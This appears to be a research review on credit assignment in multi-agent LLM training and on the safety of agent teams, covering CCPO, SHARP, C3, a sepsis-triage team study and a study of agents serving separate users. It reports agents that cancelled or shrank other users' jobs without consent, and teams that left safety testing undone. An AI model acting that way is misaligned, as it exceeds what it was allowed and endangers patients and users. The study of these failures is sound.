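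Thinker's credit = score of the pair − score of the Solver alone

The Thinker's reward is the shared reward minus the score the Solver gets alone, so the Thinker gets nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway. The Solver's score alone does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it does not change which answer is best for the Thinker. The Thinker still has the shared reward as its goal, but gets a different, possibly less noisy, estimate of its effect on that reward. The Solver is trained on a mix of the two scores.

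CCPO raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points compared with a shared reward using the same optimiser, for all four models tested. Elsewhere the results were mixed. On a small set of competition problems, one model gained 15 points and another lost 12.5. CCPO also needed more compute because the Solver had to answer twice.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar idea to a planner and several workers that use tools such as web search. Its method, SHARP, rewards each agent for the team's result, its own contribution and correct tool use. A worker gains extra credit if the team succeeds but would have failed without it, and loses credit if the team fails but would have succeeded without it. SHARP averaged 32.6 per cent on four question-answering benchmarks, against 30.8 per cent for a method that rewarded every agent only for the team's result. Because SHARP adds both individual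 credit and a tool-use reward, this comparison does not isolate the effect of individual credit.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3, a method that assigns credit by replaying the work instead of removing an agent. C3 returns to the moment before a message, tries alternative messages, and has the rest of the team finish the task several times after each one. Suppose one plan leads to a correct answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the other's, so the first gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the second gets −0.5. The method works only if the program can restore everything that affects what happens next, which is easy for agents exchanging text but not for agents that have already changed the outside world.

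In a two-agent team with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, C3 reached 82.8 per cent on MATH500, compared with 74.5 for MAGRPO. All the methods had the same number of attempts. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a different mix of benchmarks, the gains were smaller. C3 improved on the untrained team by 2.3 points and MAPPO, which trains a central network to predict scores, by 1.2.

Longer chains of agents remain difficult. Chen and colleagues split their continuations into two halves and checked whether both gave the same ranking of the opening messages. The rank correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. It fell because the first message made little difference to the result by the end of a ten-agent chain, not because the noise at each step grew with the number of agents.

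The remedies depart from equal sharing to different degrees:

| Method | Same learning signal for every agent? | Is the shared result still the only goal? |
|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO, s³, Avalon-M1 | Yes | Yes, with a charge for tokens in s³ |
| C3 | No | Yes |
| CCPO | No | Yes for the Thinker, in theory; the Solver's signal also includes its result alone |
| SHARP | No | No, agents also earn credit for correct tool use |
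| Dr. MAMR | No | No, agents also earn credit for influence and useful restarts |

C3 comes closest to keeping pooled payoffs while solving the credit problem, because it changes only how the program estimates each agent's effect on the shared result.

Training can also be unstable. ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps, and MAGRPO diverged late in the test that used longer answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists rescaling each agent's relative scores separately as a further remedy for such instability.

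### A common goal without shared training

Many groups of language model agents have not been trained together, and their users only tell them what the group should achieve. The November 2026 study *Aligning AI Teams* tested whether such a group behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. The agents were instructed to pursue a common goal but received no reward from the experiment.

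The researchers compared a single programmer with a team of one manager and eight programmers on two software tasks. The manager divided the work, and the programmers could not talk to one another. The first task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

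It could not catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients and also stay within budget. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, but the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 people. The measure of safety was the share of sepsis cases caught.

In the first task, teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested. It was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In the second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, was a poor predictor of its behaviour in another kind of team.

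The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for someone else. They recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. On average across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Among runs that matched on those three behaviours, the difference was 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. For the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one model. The analysis is statistical, so other differences between teams and single agents could also contribute.

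Other experiments changed the team's organisation. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system usually did. The most reliable arrangement combined this with a written safety specification from the manager. A similar arrangement worked in a test where agents wrote consulting proposals. None of these changes altered the group's goal, so agents who share a goal may still need somebody responsible for checking that they have achieved it.

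### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) studied agents that work for different people. It compared one coordinator serving all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent, and tested the teams with and without messages. Each agent in a team pursued its own user's goal, and payoffs were not pooled. Only the researchers' score measured the result for the whole group.

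The four settings were a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or travel bookings. Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four, partly because many agents never acted. With the shared budget, coordinators running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, teams that could exchange messages 30 per cent, and teams that could not 7 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent when teams grew from four agents to 16. Agents running on some other companies' models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per run.

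A coordinator differs from a team in three ways: it sees every request, makes every choice and weighs everybody's interests. The gap therefore does not measure the cost of keeping payoffs separate. Several of the remedies suggest that much of it came from poor coordination:

- In the merge queue, Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best value and the coordinator 92 per cent. Teams that knew the release manager's order of priorities reached about 97 per cent.
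- In the clinic, clearer rules about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3.
- In group orders, agents often checked out before reading a relevant message. Blocking checkout until they had read their messages rescued 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs, while simply running them again rescued 46 per cent.

With the shared budget, the researchers added a leader whose goal was to maximise the total value for all users. With this leader and instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. The users' own agents still had separate goals, so their payoffs were not pooled. To isolate the effect of pooling, researchers could keep the separate agents and their private requests but tell every agent to maximise the total value.

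### Rival groups with private information

In all the training experiments above, there is one group and no rival. The nearest settings each lack part of the arrangement that Yuan and colleagues modelled:

| Setting | Groups | Private information | Payoffs pooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO's writers and programmers | One | Each agent's prompt and answer | In training |
| Number-sharing teams of s³ | One | Each agent's number | In training |
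| Manager and eight programmers | One | Each agent's own work, until it is in the shared files | By instruction |
| One agent per user | As many as there are users | Each user's request | No |

The number-sharing teams and the agents with separate users both have private types. The teams share a reward but don't compete with anyone. The agents with separate users have conflicting interests, and none of them has groupmates.

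The shared computing budget would be a good setting for combining these features. Each user's finished jobs are already assigned a value, so researchers could divide 16 users into laboratories and train each user's agent on the average value for its laboratory. They could vary the size of the laboratories from one user to all 16, keep the budget fixed, and let agents see only their own laboratory's requests. Because agents can cancel one another's jobs, the experiment would also show whether agents trained to help their own laboratory do more harm to other laboratories.
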